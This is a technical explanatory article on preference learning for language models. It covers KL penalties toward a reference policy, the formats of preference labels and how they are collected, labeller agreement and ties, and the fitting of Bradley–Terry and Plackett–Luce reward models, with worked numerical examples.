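# Preference learning from rankings, comparisons and binary labels, and the constraint to stay close to a reference policy

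## Policies, preference labels and divergence

Preference learning trains a model on judgements of answers. A person, or a model standing in for one, records which answer is better or whether a single answer is good enough. Training then makes answers of the better kind more probable. Most versions also use a penalty to keep the model close to an earlier copy of itself, and the penalty grows as the two diverge. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the public encountered through ChatGPT.

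Developers apply preference learning late, after a language model has gone through pretraining (predicting the next piece of text across a huge corpus) and a round of training on example answers. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, gave the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, named the president, gave his dates in office and stopped. Preference learning accounts for only part of this difference, because models learn to answer questions mostly from the example answers. Lambert credits preference learning mainly with changes in style and tone, and with a smaller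 gain in capability.

### The probability of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, and the product is the probability of the response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

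Here x is the prompt, y is the response and π is the *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy assigns a probability to each possible action. For a chat model, the action is a whole response, so the policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before preference training. If A is two tokens long, its probability of 0.5 could be the product of 0.8 for the first token and 0.625 for the second.

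Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are very small. A hundred tokens at 0.3 each give about 10⁻⁵², which is less than the smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so a computer would round it to zero. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probabilities of the hundred tokens add up to −120.4, and those of answer A add up to −0.22 − 0.47 = −0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.5. Logarithms also turn the ratio of two models' probabilities for the same response into a difference of log-probabilities, which a program can add up token by token. Nearly every formula in preference learning contains such a difference.

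### What imitation leaves out

The training on example answers that comes first is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Somebody writes or collects good responses, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. The loss (the number that training pushes down) is the negative log-probability of the example:

SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

This is the pretraining loss without the terms for the prompt tokens. The loss starts at 0.69 when the example is A and higher, at 1.61, when it is C, because C is initially less probable.

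Only the example appears in that formula. Suppose a labeller ranks C best, B second and A worst. SFT on C raises C's probability, and A and B fall because the three probabilities must sum to one. How far each falls depends on how probable it already was. If the probabilities come from three adjustable scores, exponentiated and rescaled to sum to one, a single gradient step of size 1 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to roughly (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). The step would be the same if the labeller had ranked B last instead of A.

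In a real model, the probability of the rejected replies may not fall at all, because all replies share the same parameters. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. They also tracked the log-probability of the rejected replies, which were not used in training. The log-probabilities of both kinds of reply rose together, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than the preferred ones. Part of this rise is harmless, since both kinds are dialogue and the model was learning dialogue. The experiment was also a pilot with one small model. The formula gives a stronger argument, because the loss contains no term that would separate the probabilities of the two kinds of reply.

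Imitation learning can make use of comparisons. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes rejection sampling, which generates many responses to each prompt, ranks them, and fine-tunes the model on the top one as though a person had written it. The discarded responses never enter the loss, so a response that was nearly the best has no more effect on training than a very bad one.

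In 2023 many people thought that losing that information mattered little in practice. The paper LIMA argued that a small set of well-chosen examples was enough, on the theory that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and only its manner afterwards. Lambert replies that a few thousand examples can improve scores on a narrow group of chat evaluations, but that the gains do not always carry over to harder skills. He adds that the companies that adopted RLHF early came out ahead, though this observation is not a controlled comparison.

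Imitation is also limited to tasks where somebody can produce a good answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it. One example was a simulated robot doing a backflip. Hardly anyone could steer its joints through the movement, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

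### Three formats for a preference label

Preference labels record the information that imitation drops. The labeller who puts C first, B next and A last could leave any of these records:

| Format | Answers shown | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B and C | C over B over A |
| Pairwise comparison | A and C | C over A |
| Binary label | C alone | C is desirable |

A ranking of three answers contains three comparisons: C over B, C over A, and B over A. A single comparison between A and C leaves out B. The preferred response in a pair is conventionally called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Some formats fall between a full ranking and a single comparison. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), for example, people picked the best of four responses, which left the other three unordered.

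In one respect, binary labels carry the least information of the three formats. If the labeller marks C desirable and both A and B undesirable, the labeller's preference for B over A is lost. But binary labels also record whether the labeller found each answer desirable, which rankings and comparisons do not. Someone who finds all three answers dreadful can still rank them with C first, and the resulting record looks just like that of a labeller who was delighted with C.

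### Measuring the distance from the reference policy

Suppose training on such labels moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Measuring how far it has moved requires a fixed policy to compare it with, called the *reference policy* and written π_ref. This is a frozen copy of a model, usually the SFT model from which preference training begins. The policy and the reference are identical at the start, and each update then changes only the policy.

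The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. Then average these log-ratios, weighting each by how often the policy gives that response:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all responses y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

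| Answer | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 | −0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.92 | +0.46 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.27 |

The policy's divergence from the reference is therefore about 0.27 nats (the rounded entries seem to give 0.28). Individual terms can be negative, as A's is here, but the sum is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The largest possible value for this prompt is 1.61 nats, which a policy reaches by always answering C.

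Nobody can compute that sum for real responses because there are too many of them. In some of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, the model wrote 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes about 10¹¹³ possible responses. Practitioners estimate the sum instead. *Lecture 10*, from the course that goes with Lambert's book, gives code that samples responses from the policy, adds up their token log-probabilities under both models, and subtracts one total from the other. In the example, every sampled A contributes −0.92, every B contributes nothing and every C contributes +0.92, and over many samples the average settles near 0.27. Practitioners watch this figure during training, since a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

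KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a true distance, although people often call it "KL distance". The example above does not show this because A and C trade probabilities, which gives 0.27 nats in either order. For a policy of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the divergence is 0.50 nats with the policy first and 0.59 with the reference first, where the average runs over the reference's answers. If the policy drops A and becomes (0, 0.3, 0.7), the divergence is 0.88 nats with the policy first and infinite with the reference first, because the policy can no longer produce A, which makes up half of the reference's answers.

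The usual penalty is the *reverse* KL, which puts the policy first. It grows when the policy often gives answers that the reference rarely gives, but it penalises the policy fairly lightly for leaving out answers that the reference gives. The *forward* KL puts the fixed distribution first. SFT minimises the forward KL from the example data to the model. The log-ratio splits into two terms, and because the data's own log-probability does not depend on the model, only the SFT loss is left to minimise. Forward KL therefore pushes a model to cover everything in the data, whereas reverse KL allows it to concentrate on a few responses.

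### From labels to a trained policy

One way to get from labels to a policy is to train a *reward model* first. This network, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, learns to score preferred responses higher. For pairs, training normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores; the Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable while penalizing divergence from the reference policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), describes these two stages, preceded by SFT, as the standard pipeline. The datasets can be modest. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set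 the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Other methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, using a loss defined on the policy's own probabilities. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairwise comparisons, and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses binary labels. Both losses still compare the policy's probabilities with those of a reference policy.

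Reinforcement learning with a reward model and direct training on preference labels treat unlabelled answers differently. If there are three answers, A, B and C, and the only label prefers C to A, a reward model fitted to that label will also give B a score, which may be inaccurate. Reinforcement learning then uses that score whenever the policy generates B. Direct training on the same label never evaluates B, so B's probability changes only as a side effect of changes to the probabilities of A and C.

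The penalty and the preference labels come from separate lines of work. The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules, with a fixed copy of the pretrained network as the prior. Its rewards used no human labels; those for melodies were based on rules of music theory.

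Christiano and colleagues scaled up learning from human comparisons. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, then fitted a reward function to the people's choices. The method needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

Ziegler and colleagues then combined the two in a language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They fitted a reward model to human choices, then tuned GPT-2 by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the starting model. After 5,000 labels, people preferred the tuned model's text to the untuned model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. The judges came from the same labelling company that had supplied the training labels, so, as Ziegler and colleagues caution, these figures show that the tuned model suits those labellers' taste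 well, but not necessarily that it writes better.

DPO followed in May 2023, but the first influential models trained with it appeared only that autumn, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. More recently, some recipes have dropped the reference policy. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two 2026 models built for long tasks with tools, were trained by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty towards a reference. He says this is partly because much of this newer training relies on rewards that a program can verify, which are far harder to exploit than a reward model fitted to human preferences.

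## Choosing a label format and collecting the labels

Before collecting labels, a developer has to choose between rankings, pairwise comparisons and binary labels. The choice affects how much each labeller has to read, how much the labels cost and how much a model can learn from them.

Binary labels take the least work, because the labeller reads one response and marks it. Many chat products collect them from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, at almost no cost per label. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes binary data as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. For a comparison, the labeller must read two responses, and for a full ranking of four, they must read all four and put them in order. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) avoided human rankings because they are slow and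 expensive to collect at scale.

Wages give a rough idea of the cost of a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, participants earned $14 an hour for a task of about half an hour. The 87 participants whose work passed the quality checks produced 821 usable comparisons, or about 74 cents in wages for each. Commercial orders are much bigger, and Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. The data typically arrives in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones.

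The number of possible answers limits how much information a label can carry. A choice between two responses gives at most 1 bit. A full ranking of four responses picks one of 24 orders, so it gives at most log₂(24), or about 4.6 bits.

| Format | Responses read | Possible labels | Maximum bits | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
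| Ranking of four | 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Ranking of nine | 9 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 2.1 |

Real labels carry less information than this. If users approve of 90% of responses, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries 0.47 bits on average, because most ratings are predictable. Pairwise comparisons are the usual choice even though they look inefficient in the table, mainly because labellers can compare two answers without first agreeing on what counts as good.

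### The standard behind "desirable"

Two labellers who both prefer answer C to B and B to A would give identical comparisons, but their ratings and binary labels could still differ. On a scale from 1 to 5, a lenient labeller might give C, B and A scores of 5, 4 and 3, while a strict one gives them 3, 2 and 1. If each calls an answer desirable when it scores at least 3, the lenient labeller approves all three answers and the strict labeller approves only C.

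A binary label does not record the standard the labeller applied. A developer can set the standard in the instructions for paid labellers, but a user who clicks thumbs-down in a chat product applies their own, which may depend on what they expected from the model.

A comparison needs no such threshold, although the chosen response may still be wrong, as Lambert points out. The choice also depends on the criterion. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. That change could reverse a comparison in which the more helpful answer contained a false claim.

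AI labellers also do better when they can compare a response with an alternative. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of response quality in 47 languages, language models scored responses either singly or in pairs. Scoring in pairs made the resulting preferences up to 18.0% more accurate, even though the models still gave each response its own score. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports almost no relation between a model's absolute scores and expert judgements (R² = 0.003). Its pairwise judgements were less noisy, but still only 55% to 64% accurate.

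### How InstructGPT collected rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and screened them partly on how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. For each prompt, a contractor saw four to nine responses. The contractor rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, then ranked the whole set. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

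A ranking of K responses without ties gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Ranking was a way to collect comparisons faster, because people labeling 36 separate pairs would have to read 72 responses instead of nine.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry less information than 36 independent comparisons. With four responses, for example, six independent choices could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are consistent with a ranking. Errors are also correlated, because a labeller who misreads one of the nine responses can get up to eight pairs wrong.

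This correlation caused trouble in training. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appeared in eight pairs and could therefore influence eight separate updates. OpenAI's solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together, score each response once and average the loss over the pairs. The reward model then predicted held-out comparisons much better, and training took less computation. The averaging also stops a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. (The Plackett–Luce likelihood avoids the split into pairs altogether.)

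### Where the responses come from

InstructGPT's labellers mostly compared responses from OpenAI's own SFT models, along with some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead built a public dataset of over 40,000 pairs from the output of 17 models. Two different models responded to each prompt, and most prompts came from a log of real conversations.

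Lambert recommends data that is on-policy in a fairly loose sense, meaning responses from the current family of models, because each model has its own tendencies. The three-answer example shows why this can matter. If the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two independent samples will be A and B 30% of the time, A and C 20% of the time, and B and C 12% of the time. Labels on those pairs compare answers that the policy actually gives. If another model supplies an answer D that the policy almost never gives, a label ranking D above A may be correct, but it does not help the policy choose between B and C.

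A drawback of on-policy sampling is that the two samples will be the same answer in the remaining 38% of cases. Long responses rarely match word for word, but two from the same model may be hard to tell apart. The policy also changes during training, so labels on its early responses go out of date. Llama 2's developers collected preference data in 14 stages.

On-policy data is popular, but Lambert notes that the need for it is not well documented. Blume and colleagues provide some evidence against this need. They started with accurate video captions and had a language model add one error at a time, which gave them rankings without any human labels. A model trained on these captions scored 5.27 out of 10 for relevance, compared with 5.07 to 5.13 for three methods that used the model's own captions. But the methods differed in more than the source of the captions, and the same language model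 generated the training data and scored the results.

User logs show what people ask for. Some products also collect comparisons from users. ChatGPT has shown people two responses side by side, and the image generator Midjourney records which of several pictures users select. The sample depends on who responds. Even a planned study may select its pairs heavily. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants supplied their own ChatGPT queries, but a language model then picked 15 of each person's 100 response pairs, favouring pairs that differed greatly because of the person's stored memories. This gave participants substantial differences to judge, but the results do not describe ordinary pairs.

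### How often labellers agree

People also disagree with their own earlier choices. Ten participants in that study repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement would be this high if each choice independently matched a stable preference 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A comparison with that much noise carries at most about 0.28 bits of information about the preference, compared with at most 1 bit without noise.

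The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of the training data agreed 77.3% of the time. More recent studies have also measured AI labellers. *TaP* (2025) used 300 pairs of model responses and allowed ties. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two arguments was more persuasive, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) used 400 pairs from dementia-care dialogues. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students judged which response was more personalised and useful for someone else's profile.

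| Task | Agreement between people | AI agreement with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model responses, ties allowed | Nearly 80% | Up to 90.3% | *TaP* |
| Persuasive arguments | 56.0% | 72.0% | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |
| Dementia-care dialogue | κ = 0.52 | 81.3% | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* |
| Personalised responses, judged by outsiders | Not given | 90.1% | *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* |
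| Personalised responses, judged by the users | 68.0% (same person, three days later) | 59.6% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |

Kappa (κ) is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI figures for persuasion, dementia care and outsiders' judgements of personalisation compare the AI's labels with a majority vote of people. A majority vote is less noisy than one person's label, so an AI labeller can agree with it more often than two people agree with each other, even if it is no better a judge than either of them.

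The two results on personalisation are the most worrying in the table. An AI labeller matched outsiders' opinions 90.1% of the time, but a labeller of the same general kind matched the users' own clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. The studies used different data and questions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also found that AI labellers favoured responses based on a user's memories considerably more often than the users did. The students had to look for personalisation, whereas the users only had to say which answer they preferred.

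Agreement between AI labellers is evidence that a label is correct, but not a guarantee, since they may share the same mistakes. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, used three AI votes per pair. In a check of 100 pairs, where people reached a consensus, unanimous AI labels matched it 77.4% of the time and labels from split votes matched it 57.9% of the time.

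Human disagreement is not always error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several human labels per pair and found that labellers diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In samples of these cases, most of the disagreement came from taste or vague prompts. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and people might disagree about which they would rather read. Factual errors and other faults played a part in only 14% of the sampled cases in one dataset and 24% in the other.

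Filtering can hide the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more heavily, of 0.268 and 0.389 for their datasets. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report 0.890. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, but the kappa is also high partly because they filtered the labels. They collected three to five per pair, kept the three that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. On their scale from −3 to +3, a pair labelled +3, +2, +2, −1 and −3 would end up as +2, with the −1 and −3 discarded.

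### Strength of preference, ties and refusals to choose

Many labelling interfaces ask how much better the preferred response is. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. Stronger preferences were more stable in the repeat test of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much" better but only 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly" better. The researchers then trained and tested their reward model on only the clear preferences, which left 291 of the 821 judgements.

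Most training methods ignore the strength of a preference. The early work with the eight-point scale reduced its labels to a plain choice before fitting a reward model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) notes that the standard DPO loss also uses only the direction of a preference, and proposes a loss that takes its strength into account.

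One reason for caution is that people mean different things by "much better". In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, labels from one vendor's workers clustered around "better", while the multilingual labels, which came from another vendor, clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their workers differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking people which of two preferences is stronger, so that they don't have to give either a numerical score. Its main experiments derived the answers from existing AI scores, so they don't show how reliably people would answer.

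Ties are common when the interface allows them. They made up 18% of the judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% between closely matched models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. The Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends a 1970 method for handling ties in pairs to larger sets, but most projects avoid the problem by forbidding ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) argues that this rule has probably pushed human labels towards the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions.

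Suppose 45 people prefer C, 35 prefer A and 20 call it a tie. Dropping the ties gives C 56% of the vote, while splitting them evenly gives it 55%. The difference is small here, but dropping ties makes close comparisons look more decisive than they were. A reward model can also learn from ties directly. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how Nakano and colleagues trained one to treat both responses in a tied pair as equally likely to win.

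The agreement rates above also depend on whether ties are counted, so the same labellers can look mediocre or good. *MindTailor* (2026) cites earlier figures for agreement between people of about 63% with ties included and 81% without.

A tie may mean that both responses are excellent, that both are useless or that the labeller cannot decide. Wang and colleagues gave their labellers a separate option, "Neither response is valid", which adds some of the absolute judgement that comparisons lack. They then removed every pair for which at least one labeller chose it. This made their published comparisons cleaner but left no examples of what the labellers considered unacceptable.

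### Converting one format into another

Developers often have labels in one format and a training method that needs another. The conversions are simple, but each loses something.

| Conversion | Usual rule | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking to pairs | Make a pair from every two responses | The fact that the pairs came from one judgement |
| Pair to binary labels | Mark the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable | The link between the two responses |
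| Ratings to a pair | Prefer the response with the higher rating | How good either response was |
| Rating to binary label | Mark the response desirable if it reaches a threshold | Differences on the same side of the threshold |

Some developers keep only part of a ranking. Blume and colleagues compared training on the top two captions, on the best caption against all the others, and on the full order. For one model on one dataset, the full order scored 7.67 out of 10 for relevance, and the other two methods each scored 7.57. In a test on 100 videos, people preferred the full-order captions to the best-against-the-rest captions only 53% of the time, which could easily be chance. A full ranking can also contain invented distinctions. If a picture shows an empty table, and one caption adds a bowl of fruit while another adds a pitcher of water, there is no good reason to rank one above the other.

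Splitting pairs into binary labels creates a different problem, because the same response can receive conflicting labels. The ranking C over B over A gives three pairs and therefore six binary labels. C is labelled desirable twice and A undesirable twice, but B is labelled desirable in its pair with A and undesirable in its pair with C. The labeller never said whether B was acceptable. Ethayarajh and colleagues still trained successfully on pairs split this way.

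Ratings convert to pairs more naturally, but a 5 against a 4 produces the same preference as a 2 against a 1, and equal ratings produce none. Zhang and colleagues preserved some of the strength of preference by treating a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. Similarly, when several people label the same pair, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) records the fraction who preferred each response rather than the majority choice, so a vote of three to one becomes 0.75.

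Binary labels converted from ratings again depend on each labeller's unstated standard. With a threshold of 4, the lenient labeller's ratings of 5, 4 and 3 make C and B desirable, while the strict labeller's 3, 2 and 1 make everything undesirable. A developer could correct for this by counting only ratings above that labeller's average as desirable, which would make only C desirable in both cases. But the strict labeller may have thought all three answers were poor, in which case the correction would label a poor answer desirable.

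## Fitting a reward model to comparisons and rankings

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper, assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. Then C beats B with probability 0.73 and beats A with probability 0.88. Under this model, even a labeller with exactly these rewards would be somewhat inconsistent, choosing A over C 12% of the time.

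### Training on pairs

Nobody observes the rewards, so training looks for the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Let p be the probability that the reward model currently gives to the labeller's choice. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − p) with respect to the chosen response's reward and +(1 − p) with respect to the rejected response's reward. Each update therefore pushes the chosen reward up and the rejected reward down equally strongly, in proportion to 1 − p, the probability the model gave to the opposite choice.

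| Chosen minus rejected | Probability of the label | Loss | Push on each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Pairs that the model gets badly wrong affect training much more than pairs it already gets right, even when the labeller made a mistake. When labellers disagree about a pair, the reward gap settles at a value that reflects how they split. If 73% of them choose C over B, C's reward settles 1 above B's. If every labeller chooses C, the gap keeps widening for as long as training continues.

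The reward model's new final layer converts the network's internal vector for the text into a single number, whereas the layer it replaces produced scores for the next token. The developer usually reads this number at the last token, when the network has processed the prompt and the whole response. The network scores the chosen and rejected responses in each pair separately, and the developer then uses the gradient of the loss to update the new layer and usually the rest of the network.

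A reward model's performance depends a good deal on the model it is trained from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting points and found that those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct judged mathematics better than some models ten times their size built on Llama and Tülu. They also questioned the usual rule of making only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, since they had trained eight of their eighteen best models with two passes.

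### Rankings as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the answers still available. For the ranking C, B, A, the probability is

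P(C, B, A) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) × 1 = 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.49

The last factor is 1 because only A is left. With two answers, the ranking's probability is therefore the first factor, e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), which equals σ(r₁ − r₂). So Plackett–Luce for two answers is the Bradley–Terry model.

A developer can fit the reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability, or can split each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Splitting treats the three pairs as separate decisions, which gives the ranking a probability of 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.73 ≈ 0.47 instead of 0.49. The result is lower because about 13% of the probability goes to cycles, such as C over B, B over A and A over C, which no ranking can contain.

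Splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the right rewards with enough data, because Plackett–Luce gives each pair the same probabilities as Bradley–Terry. For example, the three rankings that place C above B have a total probability of 0.73, which is also the probability that C beats B under Bradley–Terry. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that both methods converge on the true rewards, but that fitting the full ranking has a smaller error with a lot of data. In simulations with up to 500 rankings of four or nine answers, fitting the full ranking was more accurate, and its advantage was larger with nine answers.

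The advantage may be modest in practice. If all the answers are equally good and each has its own freely adjustable reward, the paper's variance formulas imply that splitting needs about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, for the same precision. The proof also assumes that people rank according to Plackett–Luce and that the reward is a linear function of fixed features. It doesn't show which method works better when labellers get careless towards the bottom of a long list.

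### What comparisons cannot determine

If the three rewards change from 0, 1 and 2 to 10, 11 and 12, every probability above stays the same. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so each prompt's rewards include an arbitrary constant that more comparisons cannot determine. Zhu and colleagues remove this freedom in their analysis by requiring the parameters to sum to zero.

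The constant shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, so it does no harm when a policy chooses between them, but it does affect comparisons across prompts. If an answer to a cooking question scores 7 and an answer to a legal question scores 3, the cooking answer is not necessarily better. Similarly, a developer who keeps every response that scores above 5 may be selecting for prompts with high constants more than for good responses.

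Even within a prompt, the comparisons determine the relative scores of two answers only if a chain of comparisons links them. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves the loss unchanged. A neural network will still score all four answers, but how it scores one pair relative to the other then depends on what it learned from other prompts.

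Multiplying the rewards does change the probabilities. If the rewards were 0, 2 and 4, C would beat B 88% of the time instead of 73%. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, not necessarily how much better they think it is. If everyone preferred a response with one fewer typo, the fitted difference would be large even if they thought that response was only slightly better.

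### Preferences that no single reward fits

Suppose three labellers each rank the answers consistently:

| Labeller | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |

Two of the three prefer C to B, two prefer B to A, and two prefer A to C. A reward that matched these majorities would need r(C) > r(B) > r(A) > r(C), which is impossible. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, when the true split is 67–33.

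In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of cyclic preferences and found that Bradley–Terry reward models did no better on it than random guessing. Because they built the dataset to contain cycles, the result does not show how often cycles occur among ordinary responses.

Opposed tastes are probably a more common problem. Suppose C is a detailed answer and A a brief one. Half the labellers like detail and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, while the other half like brevity and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. In the pooled data, each answer wins half its comparisons against each of the others, so the fitted rewards are equal. Equal rewards fit neither group, because each labeller would choose their favourite over their least favourite 88% of the time. The disputes over length in *Diverging Preferences* could be of this kind.

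If the people who like detail make up 60% of the labellers, C beats A in 58% of comparisons and beats B in 55%. The fitted reward is then highest for C, and a policy that only maximised this reward would give everybody the detailed answer.

Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, reaches a similar conclusion from medical statistics. The Plackett–Luce formula has the same form as the Cox model, which statisticians use to analyse survival times. The Cox model assumes that one patient's risk is a constant multiple of another's. Applied to preferences, this assumption rules out some combinations of opinions, such as half of people rating one answer 5 and the other half rating it 1, while everyone rates a second answer 3. Nagpal expects Plackett–Luce to misestimate preferences on polarising subjects, but the paper includes no experiment that measures the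 error.

### Fitting several rewards

One response is to fit a separate reward for each group, without knowing in advance who belongs to which. A mixture of Plackett–Luce models does this by alternately estimating the probability that each ranking came from each group and refitting each group's reward with those probabilities as weights.

Pairs may not contain enough information for this. In the evenly divided example, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all the labellers chose at random. Rankings of three would distinguish the two cases. The orders A, B, C and C, B, A would each appear 26% of the time and the other four 12% each, whereas random choice would produce all six equally often.

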